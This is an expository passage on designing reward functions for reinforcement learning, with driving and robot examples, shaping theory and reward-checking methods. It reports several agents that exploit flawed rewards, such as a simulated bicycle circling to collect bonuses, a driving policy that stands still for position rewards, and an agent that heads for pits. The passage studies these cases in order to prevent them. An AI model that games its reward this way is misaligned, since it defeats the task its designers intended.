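The order in which a rulebook ranks its rules can greatly change what the car does. In one experiment, the planner estimated that two vehicles had appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, while the car was moving at 9.5 metres per second. With braking limited to 3.5 metres per second squared, the car could not stop in time. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the car swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to slow down before the impact. When avoiding collisions that would be the car's fault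 ranked above avoiding those caused by others, the car stayed in its lane, even though the impact there would be faster.

The main weakness of a strict order is that the smallest gain on a high rule outweighs any loss on the rules below it. If the top rule is to minimise the risk of a collision, and driving always carries some risk, the car scores best by never setting out. The usual solution is to set a threshold, as Censi and colleagues do when they score clearance as max(0, C₀ − gap). A gap wider than C₀ then counts as full compliance, and the lower rules determine the choice. Someone still has to choose C₀ or learn it from data, even though Abouelazm and colleagues recommend rulebooks as an alternative to priority methods that need hand-tuned thresholds.

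Censi and colleagues also let a designer merge rules of equal rank into a weighted sum, which can bring weights back. In a test of lane changes near a junction, changing the weight altered the car's path. Their production system had about 15 rules. They estimated that covering all the driving rules in Massachusetts or Singapore, including minor ones such as not scaring farm animals, would take about 200 rules in roughly a dozen priority groups.

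### Multiplying by penalties

Knox and colleagues point out that a sum may be the wrong form if success means reaching the destination *and* not crashing. A product expresses this more directly:

G = progress × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Each penalty factor p covers one kind of fault. It is 1 if the taxi avoided that fault and lower if it didn't. A completed ride in which the taxi ran one red light (0.7) and braked roughly (0.9) scores 0.63. If the factor for a collision is 0, any ride with a collision scores 0, however fast or smooth the rest of it was. The CaRL driving reward, described in a later section, multiplies progress by penalties.

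But if any collision reduces the score to its minimum of zero, a scraped bumper, a fatal crash and a taxi that never leaves the kerb all score the same. A policy that arrives once in ten attempts and crashes on the other nine averages 0.1, which is better than the score for staying parked. The designer can fix this by adding a separate negative term for collisions, but then again has to decide how large it should be. Small penalties also compound quickly, with ten factors of 0.95 reducing a perfect score of 1 to 0.60.

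### Choosing the weights after training

A designer can also postpone choosing the weights. Multi-objective methods keep the attributes separate during training and produce a set of policies that balance them differently. Some estimate the total of each attribute that a policy will collect, as a list of numbers ψ. The policy's score under any weights w is then the weighted sum w · ψ, so the operator can compare policies under new weights without retraining. Knox and colleagues give the example of frequently changing energy prices, which would require only a new weight for fuel.

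The brisk and steady policies could both be in such a set. A passenger who would accept a hard brake to save two minutes gets the brisk policy, and a passenger with a sleeping baby gets the steady one. This works well for two attributes, but covering every balance between eight takes far more policies. Somebody must still choose the weights before the taxi sets off and can choose them badly.

### Goals that no step-by-step reward expresses

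All these methods assume that the designer can express the goal as a reward. Standard algorithms use a *Markov reward*, which depends only on the current state and action, and sometimes the next state. Abel and colleagues proved that no Markov reward can express some tasks.

For example, suppose an electric taxi passes a north charger and then a south charger, and should stop at exactly one of them. The state records only the taxi's location. Let the reward be *a* for stopping at the north charger, *b* for stopping at the south charger, and 0 for driving past. Stopping only at the north charger must beat not stopping, so *a* > 0. Stopping only at the south charger must beat stopping at both, so *b* > *a* + *b*, which means *a* < 0. No value of *a* satisfies both conditions. Abel and colleagues use an example with the same structure, in which a system must take each of two actions in exactly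 one of two states. In their example, any reward that makes the two correct policies optimal also makes the two incorrect ones optimal.

"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" gives an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward for a task or reports that none exists. The algorithm needs a complete model of the environment. Even if a task has a suitable reward in each of two environments, there may be no single reward that works in both.

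In the taxi example, the designer can reward the first charging stop and penalise another if the state also records whether the car has already charged. A *reward machine* does this systematically. It has a small set of modes, such as "not yet charged" and "charged", each with its own reward, and rules for switching between them. Recording the whole history would be more general, but the number of possible histories grows so fast with their length that learning becomes impractical.

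Memory doesn't help with every goal. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that a single reward can reproduce a ranking of policies based on several rewards only if that ranking corresponds to a weighted sum of them. Except in trivial cases, then, no single reward exactly reproduces strict priorities or limits on averages. If safety has a weight of 1,000 and progress a weight of 1, a policy can still raise its score by giving up 0.001 of safety for slightly more than 1 of progress, and a larger weight only changes the rate. A weighted sum fails to reproduce the limit on hard braking for a different reason. At λ = 1.25, the brisk policy, the steady policy and every mixture of them score the same, so the reward can't single out the mixture that just meets the limit.

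Some instructions concern what the taxi *could* do, such as never entering a street from which it can't get back to the depot. Skalse and Abate show that a designer can write a reward for this instruction in one known city, in effect by listing those streets. They also show that no single ordinary reward expresses it for every city.

Other training methods can handle many of these goals. Skalse and Abate cite existing algorithms for limits and for strict priorities. They also suggest that a learner could directly follow the slope of the goal function if it is a smooth function of the average returns. *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of stating an objective, including reward machines and a logic for statements about time. None is both easy to optimise with current techniques and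 able to express everything the others can.

How much this matters in practice depends on what the designer needs from the reward. If the designer only needs a particular fixed, deterministic policy to be optimal, some Markov reward will make it so. Skalse and Abate consider this standard too weak, because learners in complex environments rarely find the best policy, so the reward must also rank imperfect policies correctly. Their objection is fair, but for a taxi, badly chosen weights are probably a more common problem than goals that no Markov reward can express.

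### Who should set the weights

Passengers, pedestrians and operators have different preferences about a drive, so they would choose different weights. The economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem about combining such preferences in 1955, and Skalse and Abate extend it to reinforcement learning. Suppose each person, and the group as a whole, ranks gambles by expected utility, and the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever every member is. Then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. The theorem doesn't determine the weights.

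Engineers often set the weights by trial and error. *Risk-based path planning for autonomous vehicles* (2022) proposes that psychologists do part of this work. Its planner assigns a risk value to each kind of road user, with pedestrians highest, but the paper acknowledges that there are no exact rules for choosing the values.

Ethical theory offers principles, but they can conflict. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) combines four of them. Suppose one manoeuvre puts a risk of 5 on the cyclist and 1 on the passenger, and a second puts 4 on the cyclist and 3 on the passenger. The Bayes principle minimises total risk, so it favours the first manoeuvre, with a total of 6 rather than 7. The equality principle favours the second, which shares the risk more evenly. The maximin principle also favours the second, because the largest risk to any one person is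 4 rather than 5. The responsibility principle gives less weight to risks borne by people who caused the danger, so the cyclist's risk would count for less if the cyclist had run a red light. The algorithm combines the four principles in a weighted sum, and someone must choose those weights too.

Censi and colleagues argue that priorities concerning safety and liability should be set by national or global regulations after an informed public debate, rather than by engineers. Manufacturers would fill in the rest. This seems the best answer for harms outside the car. The passenger can mostly choose between a faster and a smoother ride, since it is the passenger who arrives late or feels the braking. But the passenger can't accept a narrower gap on the cyclist's behalf, so someone accountable to both of them has to set that limit.

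## Adding intermediate rewards without changing the goal

A reward function with the right outcomes and the right weights can still give the learner nothing to learn from. Suppose a robot arm earns 1 for opening a drawer and 0 otherwise, and opening it takes twenty correct movements in a row, each chosen from four options. An untrained policy that moves at random succeeds about once in a trillion attempts. A simulator running a million attempts a second would need about thirteen days to produce one success. Until then every attempt scores 0, so the scores don't indicate which changes would improve the policy.

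One success is seldom enough. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on puzzles. They collected attempts in groups and rewarded only the outcome. When the right action was rare, a training run learned it either everywhere or not at all. The best predictor of whether a run learned the action was the expected number of groups in which it succeeded. With about 35 such groups, the chance was even, though this threshold varied with the learning rate and model size.

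*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) compared four training methods on a puzzle that the starting model never solved, and all of them failed. Even the method that rewarded progress failed, because it estimated progress from how often the model went on to succeed. The four methods did work in a setting where the starting model succeeded about 20% of the time.

Designers therefore often reward signs of progress that can appear before the robot first succeeds, such as a shorter distance between the gripper and the drawer handle. Knox and colleagues found some kind of reward shaping in 13 of 19 driving papers. They warn that shaping can speed up learning while lowering the best performance the policy can reach. The designer may notice the faster learning but not the lower limit on performance.

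### A bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a policy to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded riding towards the goal but did not penalize riding away from it. The bicycle circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres, according to a passage quoted in Klassen's *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016).

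Suppose the bicycle starts 1,000 metres from the goal, earns one point for each metre it moves closer, and loses nothing for moving away. If it rides in a circle of radius 30 metres, it gets 60 metres closer on one half of each loop and 60 metres further away on the other, so each loop earns 60 points. After 17 loops it has 1,020 points, more than the 1,000 it would earn by riding straight to the goal, and it can keep circling until the episode ends.

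If the designer also deducts a point for every metre lost, a loop earns 60 − 60 = 0. A ride to the goal still earns 1,000, regardless of detours.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, rebuilt the faulty bonus in two small grid worlds, where the agent has to find the one gap in a wall or a line of lava. An agent that shuttled between two neighbouring squares could collect about as much reward as one that reached the goal. The agent did not learn the task in any of the 20 training runs with this bonus, and the final policies looped in almost every episode.

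Giving the reward for each milestone only once also stops the circling, but *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that a one-time bonus can still change which behaviour scores best. Suppose the robot arm gets 0.5 for touching the drawer handle and 1 for opening the drawer. A policy that always touches the handle and opens the drawer four times in ten averages 0.9, while one that pulls the drawer by its edge and opens it eight times in ten averages 0.8.

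### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the general form of the rule that fixes the bicycle. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, as a rough estimate of how promising the state is. For the bicycle, Φ could be minus the distance to the goal. Whenever the system moves from s to s′, it receives its ordinary reward plus

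F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor for one step of delay. Over three steps the added rewards come to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

The first bracket adds γΦ(s₁) and the second subtracts it. Every later term except the last cancels in the same way. Over N steps the total is γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀), whatever path the system took from s₀ to s_N.

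The policy cannot affect Φ(s₀), the potential of its starting state. In a task that never ends, γᴺΦ(s_N) approaches zero as N grows, provided γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded. Shaping then changes the return of every policy by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so the ranking of policies, including which are best, stays the same.

The γ in the formula is easy to forget, but without it an agent can again gain reward by going in a loop. Suppose γ is 0.9, and one step raises the potential from 0 to 60 while the next returns it to 0. A bonus equal to the plain difference gives 60 and then −60, which is discounted to −54, for a net gain of 6. The correct formula gives 54 and then −60, which is also discounted to −54, for a total of zero. Single steps within a loop can still earn a positive reward, as *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes.

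Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling the whole reward, no other kind of added reward keeps the best policies best in every environment, so a designer who uses another kind needs to know something about the particular task. Robotics researchers still use the formula. *Beyond Pixels* (2026) applies it to real-world manipulation with a success reward of 0 or 1, and *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) gets the potential from a model that takes images and text.

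### How the episode ends

Most training runs in episodes that end on success, failure or a time limit. The leftover term γᴺΦ(s_N) then depends on where the episode ended, which the policy can influence. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two possible end states. The first gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, while the second gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000. With γ at 0.99, entering the first yields 100 + 0.99 × 10 = 109.9 and entering the second yields 0.99 × 1,000 = 990, so the shaped reward is higher for the state that originally gave none.

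The solution is to set the potential to zero in whatever state ends the episode. Grześ applies this even to states where the episode ended only because the time limit expired. If γ is 1, the theorem also assumes that every policy eventually ends the episode.

As a side effect, this rule can give a large shaping reward for a fall. Suppose γ is 1 and the bicycle tips over when it is 900 metres from the goal, which ends the episode. The potential jumps from −900 to 0, so the fall adds 900 to the 100 the bicycle received for the first hundred metres. The total of 1,000 is the same shaping reward that a successful ride gets. Only the true reward distinguishes the two, as it should. But a policy that has never reached the goal hasn't received that reward yet, and a fall may be the most highly rewarded step it has experienced so far.

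### Slow learners and early deaths

Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured this effect in the lava grid world, where stepping into lava ends the episode. They compared a potential based on straight-line distance to the goal with one based on the shortest safe path. Each row of the table covers ten training runs, and the last column covers the first sixth of training.

| Added reward | Final success rate | Runs that never learned | Early episodes ending in lava |
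|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 1 | 22.5% |
| Straight-line potential | 61% | 3 | 53.3% |
| Shortest-path potential | 93% | 0 | 28.9% |
| Bonus with no charge for moving away | 0% | 10 | 7.7% |

The theorem covers both potentials, but only the shortest-path one sped up learning. The straight line often leads into the lava rather than to the gap, and the straight-line potential more than doubled early deaths without reliably speeding up learning. For a robot learning on real hardware, those deaths would mean broken parts. Even with the shortest-path potential, three of ten runs never learned the task with a wall when the agent could see only a small area around itself, whereas all ten unshaped runs learned it. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested one explanation and found it insufficient, and the cause is still unknown.

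Many learning algorithms keep an estimate of the future reward for each action in each state. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proves that, for these algorithms, shaping with a potential Φ has the same effect as adding Φ to the starting estimates. The choice of potential matters partly because it sets the learner's first guess, and correcting a bad guess through experience can take a very long time.

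Even with a perfect potential, learning can fail if the starting value estimates are poorly chosen. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) used the true value of every state as the potential on a 25-by-25 grid. The best action then earns exactly 0 and all others earn less. Learning was quick with starting estimates of 0, but with estimates of 1 or −1 the policy had not converged after 100,000 steps. At 1, every untried action looks better than the best one, so the learner has to try them all. At −1, a mediocre action tried early looks better than a good one not yet tried, and the learner tends to stick with it.

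### Help that leaves the reward alone

A designer can also make early success more likely while rewarding only success. The oldest way is to demonstrate the task to the learner. Schaal, in *Learning From Demonstration*, observed that people rarely learn a task from scratch, and investigated using demonstrations to prime a robot's policy or its estimates of future reward. Many current robot policies start from a large pretrained model that already succeeds some of the time. *Self-Improving Vision-Language-Action Models with Data Generation via Residual RL* (2025) improves such a policy with a single reward of 0 or 1 at the end of each episode.

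Demonstrations take human time, and a policy that relies on them may do poorly in situations the demonstrators never met. Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, varied the starting positions instead. In simulation, an attempt to insert a peg could start with the gripper anywhere above the table, close to the peg, or holding the peg in mid-air, or with the peg already partly in the hole. Attempts that started with the peg partly in the hole sometimes succeeded by accident. The policy learned to succeed from those starts first, then from starts further and further from the goal, although nobody had scheduled them in that order.

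On the harder versions of the tasks, this method did far better than three alternatives that each had 100 successful demonstrations. The policies inserted the peg in 95% of simulated attempts, screwed in a table leg in 94% and fitted a drawer in 90%. On a real robot, versions that worked from camera images succeeded in 85%, 56% and 15% of attempts, respectively. The method depends on a simulator that can put the robot and the object anywhere, which is hard to do with real equipment and impossible for a taxi in traffic.

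Another option is a *curriculum*, a schedule of tasks that get harder. In the master's thesis *Navigating in a Simulated Environment*, a policy could not learn a navigation task from a sparse reward in the time available, but with a curriculum the success rate reached 99%. Randløv (2000), in *Shaping in Reinforcement Learning by Changing the Physics of the Problem*, proposed changing the physics of the task, which for a bicycle might mean something like training wheels.

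Designers who still want shaping can make it temporary. *AtomicRL* (2026), on long manipulation tasks, steadily lowers the weight of the shaping reward so that the reward for success dominates later in training. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) describes PIES, a method that shrinks the shaping reward during training so that the best policies by the end are those for the original reward. Temporary shaping rewards don't have to fit the potential formula, but a policy that has learned to ride in circles may keep doing so after the bonus is gone.

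### Dense rewards when computing power is plentiful

The strongest recent evidence against dense rewards comes from driving. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) trained driving policies in a simulator with each of two rewards. The dense one, from an earlier system called Roach, adds up terms for speed, position and orientation, with hand-written rules setting the right values. The simpler one rewards the share of the route completed, reduces that reward for minor faults, and ends the episode after a collision.

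Each policy's score was its route completion, reduced for each infraction. When each policy update used 256 recorded driving steps, the dense reward led to a score of 34 and the simple reward to 21. With 1,024 steps per update, the dense reward's score fell to 2 and the simple reward's rose to 38. At the larger size, the policy trained on the dense reward got stuck standing still on many routes, which earned it high rewards for position and orientation. In other runs, it learned to wait at green lights.

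With each reward at its better setting, the scores were 38 and 34, a gap about as large as the variation between runs. The larger gain came later, when big updates let training spread over many simulators and the simple reward led to a score of 64 with 300 million driving steps. Jaeger and colleagues also argue that hand-written rules limit how good the policy can get, because the reward scores the rules' choices as best even where they aren't.

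But the simple reward still gives credit for progress at every step, so the experiment doesn't show that a car can learn from a reward for arrival alone. It also didn't test potential-based shaping, since the Roach terms don't have that form. The results of Yin and colleagues call for the same caution. They used one fixed reward for all their tasks and found that many parallel simulations were essential, but that reward includes general terms for moving the gripper to the object and the object to its target. In both projects, more computing power replaced task-specific hints, but the reward still included a simple measure of progress.

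A sparser reward sometimes slows training without hurting final performance. In *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a policy learned to bring a sample to a target orientation. When the intermediate rewards were removed, leaving only a fixed penalty per step and a reward for finishing, the policy learned more slowly but reached the same performance.

Researchers who train robot arms tend to defend dense rewards. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *SRPO* that outcome rewards alone carry too little information and waste failed attempts, some of which nearly succeeded. *DenseReward* (2026) reports that adding a learned progress score to the success reward matched or improved on the success reward alone. The results in *AtomicRL* suggest why there is evidence for both dense rewards and outcome rewards alone. Dense rewards sped up learning while success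 was rare, but later they could pull the policy towards small local gains. With one of the two training algorithms, a reward for each completed subtask worked better than a finer-grained one.

More computing power allows more attempts, which is enough when success is merely rare, but the number of attempts needed grows too fast as tasks get longer. If the drawer needed thirty correct movements instead of twenty, the thirteen-day wait for a random success would become about 36,000 years. A demonstration, a start with the drawer half open, or a reward for getting closer to the handle each removes most of that wait. Only the reward can change which policy is best, so a designer who can get the same help from demonstrations or starting positions has good reason to try them first.

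## Checking a reward function before training on it

Simple arithmetic on a reward function can reveal many of its faults before training. Knox and colleagues put together eight checks and applied them to 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving. They studied ten closely and wrote to the research teams for missing details.

| Check | A reward function fails if | Failure is | Driving papers that failed |
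|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | it pays for a way of driving, with no guarantee that the best policy stays the same | a fault | 13 of 19 shaped the reward |
| 2. Preference order | it gives the worse of two trajectories the higher return | a fault | 7 of 9 |
| 3. Risk tolerance | it favours a gamble that people would refuse | a fault | 9 of 9 |
| 4. Learnable loopholes | trained policies misbehave in a way that raises the return | a fault | no glaring case, one subtle one |
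| 5. Missing attributes | an outcome that people care about doesn't affect the return | a fault | 10 of 10 |
| 6. Redundant attributes | two terms count the same outcome | a warning | no count |
| 7. Trial and error | the designer tuned it until trained policies behaved well | a warning | 8 of 8 |
| 8. Incomplete description | the paper omits part of the problem, such as the discount factor | a warning | 9 of 10 |

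The fifth row, on missing attributes, is the most debatable. There is no agreed list of what a driving reward must contain, and Knox and colleagues compared the papers with their own list. Their earlier version counted missing attributes as a warning, so four checks showed a fault and the other four gave only warnings.

The first check is whether each term in the reward measures an outcome or a way of driving. A term that rewards a way of driving needs a guarantee that it won't change the optimal policy, such as the one potential-based shaping provides. Eight of the ten papers studied closely used reward shaping, and none of them separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed a guarantee. One team did report that shaping caused harm, because its racing car kept to the middle of the track, where the reward was highest, instead of taking the fastest line.

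Designers still reward many driving behaviors. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists rewards for heading and steady steering, and a small bonus for every step without a collision. A parked car also earns that bonus unless the designer limits it to moving cars.

The check for loopholes is the only one that needs a trained policy. The designer takes a trajectory that includes bad behaviour, removes that behaviour while changing as little else as possible, and compares the two returns. If a taxi ride has a lower return when the taxi waits at a red light than when it drives through, the reward function probably rewards running the light.

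Redundant terms are easier to overlook. A penalty for collisions and a penalty for repair costs both count damage to the car, but the first also covers injured people and the second also covers ordinary wear. The designer therefore can't just delete one, and has to move damage to the car into a single term.

An incomplete description matters because the return depends on more than the reward formula. A penalty of 0.1 per step adds up to 1 point per second at ten steps per second, but only 0.05 points per second at one step every two seconds. The discount factor can also change which action is best. If a car can get 1 point now or 2 points one step later, it should take the 1 point when the discount factor is below 0.5 and wait when it is above 0.5. Only one of the ten papers fully specified its reward, discount factor, step length and conditions for ending an episode.

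### A crash or a parked car

In his lecture, Knox calls comparing preference orders "the most powerful method I'm aware of". The designer picks two trajectories that everybody would rank the same way, then calculates both returns to check that the reward function ranks them that way too. For driving, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. They could estimate both returns for nine of the ten papers; in the tenth, a collision appeared to be impossible. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash the higher return.

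In most of these cases, the collision penalty was far too small relative to the other terms. The reward for CIRL, a driving system from 2018, gives the car its speed in kilometres per hour at each step, with ten steps a second. Driving 500 metres at 60 km/h takes 300 steps and adds up to 18,000. The collision subtracts 100, and a second spent in the oncoming lane subtracts another 1,000, so the drive with the crash still scores 16,900, while staying parked scores 0. At 60 km/h, two steps of driving are enough to offset the penalty for hitting a pedestrian.

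The reward published with CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, gives one point for each metre of progress. In Knox and colleagues' reconstruction, wrecking the car completely subtracts 0.00002 points, the same amount the car earns by moving a fiftieth of a millimetre.

These figures assume a speed and a route length, usually one kilometre. Knox and colleagues publish every calculation and expect other reasonable assumptions to lead to the same conclusions. One of the seven rewards came from a racing video game, where real safety standards don't apply.

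### How much risk a reward function accepts

Even a reward function that ranks the crash below the parked car can accept too much risk, as with the policy that crashes on one ride in ten. To measure that risk, the designer adds a successful drive and finds the *indifference point*, the probability p of success at which driving and staying parked have the same average return:

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

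Suppose a finished 10-kilometre drive earns 100, a crash halfway earns 50 − C, where C is the collision penalty, and staying parked earns 0. Then 0 = 100p + (1 − p)(50 − C), which gives

p / (1 − p) = (C − 50) / 100

This ratio is the number of finished drives per crash. Each finished drive covers 10 kilometres and each crash adds another 5, so the distance per collision at the indifference point is

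[(C − 50)/100 + 0.5] × 10 km = (C/100) × 10 km

With a crash penalty of C = 250, a car that crashes every 25 kilometres scores the same as one that stays parked. Two finished drives earn 100 each, and a drive that ends in a crash earns −200 after the penalty, for a total of 0. This happens even though the penalty is 2.5 times the reward for a whole trip. If the operator wants at least 800,000 kilometres per collision, C has to be 8,000,000.

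Both driving papers whose rewards ranked the crash correctly failed this test. One reward, for crossing a junction, subtracts 0.01 per step and 10 for a collision, and adds 1 for getting across. The total is 0.8 for a success, −10.1 for a crash and −1 for waiting until time runs out. Trying to cross and waiting therefore have the same expected reward when the chance of success is 9.1/10.9, or 0.83, and trying scores higher as long as the car crashes less than about one time in six. On a 20-metre crossing, that break-even rate is a collision every 110 metres. For the other reward, it is one every 1.02 kilometres.

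Knox and colleagues calculated a crash rate for drunk teenage drivers by multiplying the rate of police-reported crashes among American drivers aged 16 and 17 by 37, an estimate of how much being drunk raises the risk. A car could crash about 2,000 times as often as that and still be acceptable under even the strictest of the nine rewards. In the 10-kilometre example, the crash penalty would have to be roughly 20,000 to match the drunk teenagers' rate.

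### Will a large penalty teach the car to stay parked?

Knox and colleagues consider the objection that a large crash penalty can stop a car from learning to drive. A policy crashes often at the start of training. If it crashes on every second drive and the penalty C is 8,000,000, it averages about −4,000,000 per drive, while a parked car gets 0. The learning algorithm will correctly favour staying parked over driving with this policy, but a parked car gains no experience from which to improve. A designer might therefore keep the penalty low so that the car keeps practising.

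They reply that how low the penalty must be depends on how well the policy currently drives, whereas the true reward describes the task and shouldn't change with the learner. They suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or treating the low penalty as temporary shaping. In the example, driving has a higher return than parking when the car covers more than C/10 kilometres per collision, so a policy that crashes every 100 kilometres can train with any penalty C below 1,000. The designer raises the penalty to its true value as the policy improves.

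This seems right in principle, but Knox and colleagues did not test it and leave that for future work. It would be difficult in practice because a car that has one collision every 800,000 kilometres finishes about 80,000 drives between crashes. Training would have to cover millions of kilometres before the average return could distinguish a policy that meets the target from one that crashes twice as often.

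The learning software can also undo the penalty, because some algorithms clip every reward to a fixed range, such as −1 to 1. Knox gives the example of a reward function with −1,000,000 for a collision and +1 for arriving. After clipping, the collision penalty is only −1, so one arrival cancels out one collision. The designer therefore has to run the checks on the rewards the learner receives.

### What trial and error does to a reward function

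Eight of the research teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards. All eight had written a weighted sum and then changed its terms or weights by trial and error until they were satisfied with the trained policy. This may be why the survey found no obvious loopholes, since a designer who saw a car driving in circles would have fixed the reward.

A reward function can overfit to one learning algorithm and its settings. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) measured this in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, using a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. An agent has 200 steps and should spend as many of them as possible not hungry. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

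They trained policies on 5,196 versions of these four numbers and ranked the versions by how long the agents went without hunger. When they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and trained again, the new ranking was almost unrelated to the old one, with a rank correlation of 0.07 (1 would mean identical rankings). Changing the learning rate gave a correlation of 0.11. In a smaller test with 107 reward functions, they compared four learning algorithms in pairs and found correlations from −0.08 to 0.25.

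Booth and colleagues then gave the task to 30 people who had studied reinforcement learning or used it in research, most of them doctoral students. Each had an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings. When the food and water were in neighbouring corners, the optimal policy was correct for 25 of the 30 submitted reward functions. When they were in opposite corners, it was correct for only 14, so 53% of the participants had failed to express the task in their reward functions.

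Many participants also tried a better reward and then abandoned it. Booth and colleagues retested the rewards of 22 people who had tried more than one reward and whose final choice worked at least in the easy layouts. For 15 of them (68%), an earlier attempt clearly beat the final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. With one of these algorithms, a reward that one person abandoned scored 138,092, while the one they chose instead scored 1,031.

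The most common mistake was to treat the reward as a grade for each state. Of the 30 participants, 83% chose their numbers by asking how good it was to be in each condition, and only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. The best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever, even though the order of the values looks reasonable. A hungry agent with enough to drink collects 0.3 at nearly every step, while an agent that leaves to eat soon becomes thirsty and loses a point for each step on the way back when it is also hungry.

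The study used one toy task and a one-hour session, so professionals with more time might do better. But a taxi's reward has many more than four numbers, and its designer has no undisputed count of good steps to compare it with. In the study, any of the available algorithms could also learn well enough from the simple reward of 1 for each step without hunger, but 97% of the participants added shaping.

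A designer can guard against this mistake by stating in words what the return counts. For example, if the agent gets a bonus for each step towards a goal, the return counts the steps it takes towards the goal. The agent can keep raising that count without ever arriving, as the circling bicycle did.

Some trial and error is legitimate. Knox and colleagues accept it for tuning a separate shaping reward, and when watching a policy changes the designer's mind about what the task requires. A designer who sees the taxi pass too close to a cyclist may realise that the list of outcomes was incomplete. But the designer has to know that the reward caused the behaviour before drawing that conclusion.

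If a task is small enough to solve exactly, the designer can check the reward function by computing the best policy under it. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026), a teaching tool, has a grid with pits that the agent should avoid. When falling into a pit earns a reward of 20, the best policy heads for the nearest pit, and the agent learned to do so in all ten training runs. When the pit reward is below about 7.8, the best policy avoids the pits. An agent may still learn to end up in one, but this is a failure of learning rather than of the reward. The tool's developers at first mistook such a case for reward hacking.

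### Scoring a reward function against a person's ranking

The test of preference orders gives a yes or no for each pair of trajectories. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient from *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* combines many such comparisons into one score. Its full formula also allows for ties:

(P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)]

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward function rank in the same order, and Q is the number they rank in opposite orders. X is the number of pairs with equal returns that the person does not consider equal, and Y is the number of pairs with different returns that the person considers equal.

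Suppose a person ranks a finished ride above a parked taxi and the parked taxi above a crash, but the reward function gives both the parked taxi and the crash a return of 0. Then P = 2, Q = 0, X = 1 and Y = 0, and the coefficient is 2/√6, or about 0.82. In the example with the policy that crashes on one ride in ten, the person and the reward function agree on five pairs and disagree on one, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

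Potential-based shaping doesn't change the coefficient, provided the episodes never end and the trajectories in each pair start from the same distribution of situations. This is useful because such shaping doesn't change the task either.

A person may need to rank only a few trajectories. On a version of the food-and-water grid, scores from 12 varied trajectories correlated closely with scores from 1,200. In a study, 11 practitioners picked the better of two reward functions 65% of the time when they saw only the functions, and 93% of the time when they also saw the coefficient. They also seemed to decide faster with the coefficient, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the measured times did not include producing the ranking.

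Writing a reward is harder than choosing between two. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, another 11 practitioners set eight reward weights for a simulated spacecraft that should land between two flags. Policies trained on their rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts when the practitioners had seen the coefficient and in 20% when they hadn't. The groups had only six and five members, and the standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Practitioners who saw the coefficient still adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the others. The researchers therefore also developed a method that fits the reward to the rankings automatically.

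The coefficient counts every pair equally, which is a weakness for safety. Twelve trajectories make 66 pairs. A reward function that ranks a crash above a parked car but orders the other 65 pairs correctly still has a coefficient of (65 − 1)/66, or 0.97. A designer should therefore separately check the pairs where a mistake would be most harmful.

### Drives that nobody thought of

All these checks depend on which trajectories the designer chooses to compare. Before the motorway experiment of Pan and colleagues, few designers would have thought to calculate the return of a car that stops permanently on the slip road. Running the starting policy a few hundred times, as *CriticHack* (2026) does for rewards computed from camera images, produces some trajectories that the designer did not plan, but a policy's worst behaviour may appear only after long training.

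He and Dragan (2021), in *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, use a computer to search for situations the designer should check. Their method treats the designer's weights as evidence about the true weights, but only in the situations the designer has considered so far. Many other weights would fit the same evidence. For instance, if the designer has tested the taxi only on empty roads, a large weight and a tiny weight on the distance to cyclists lead to the same driving. The method looks for a new situation that would best distinguish between the weights that still fit, such as a narrow street with a cyclist and a parked van. The designer then revises the weights, and the search starts again.

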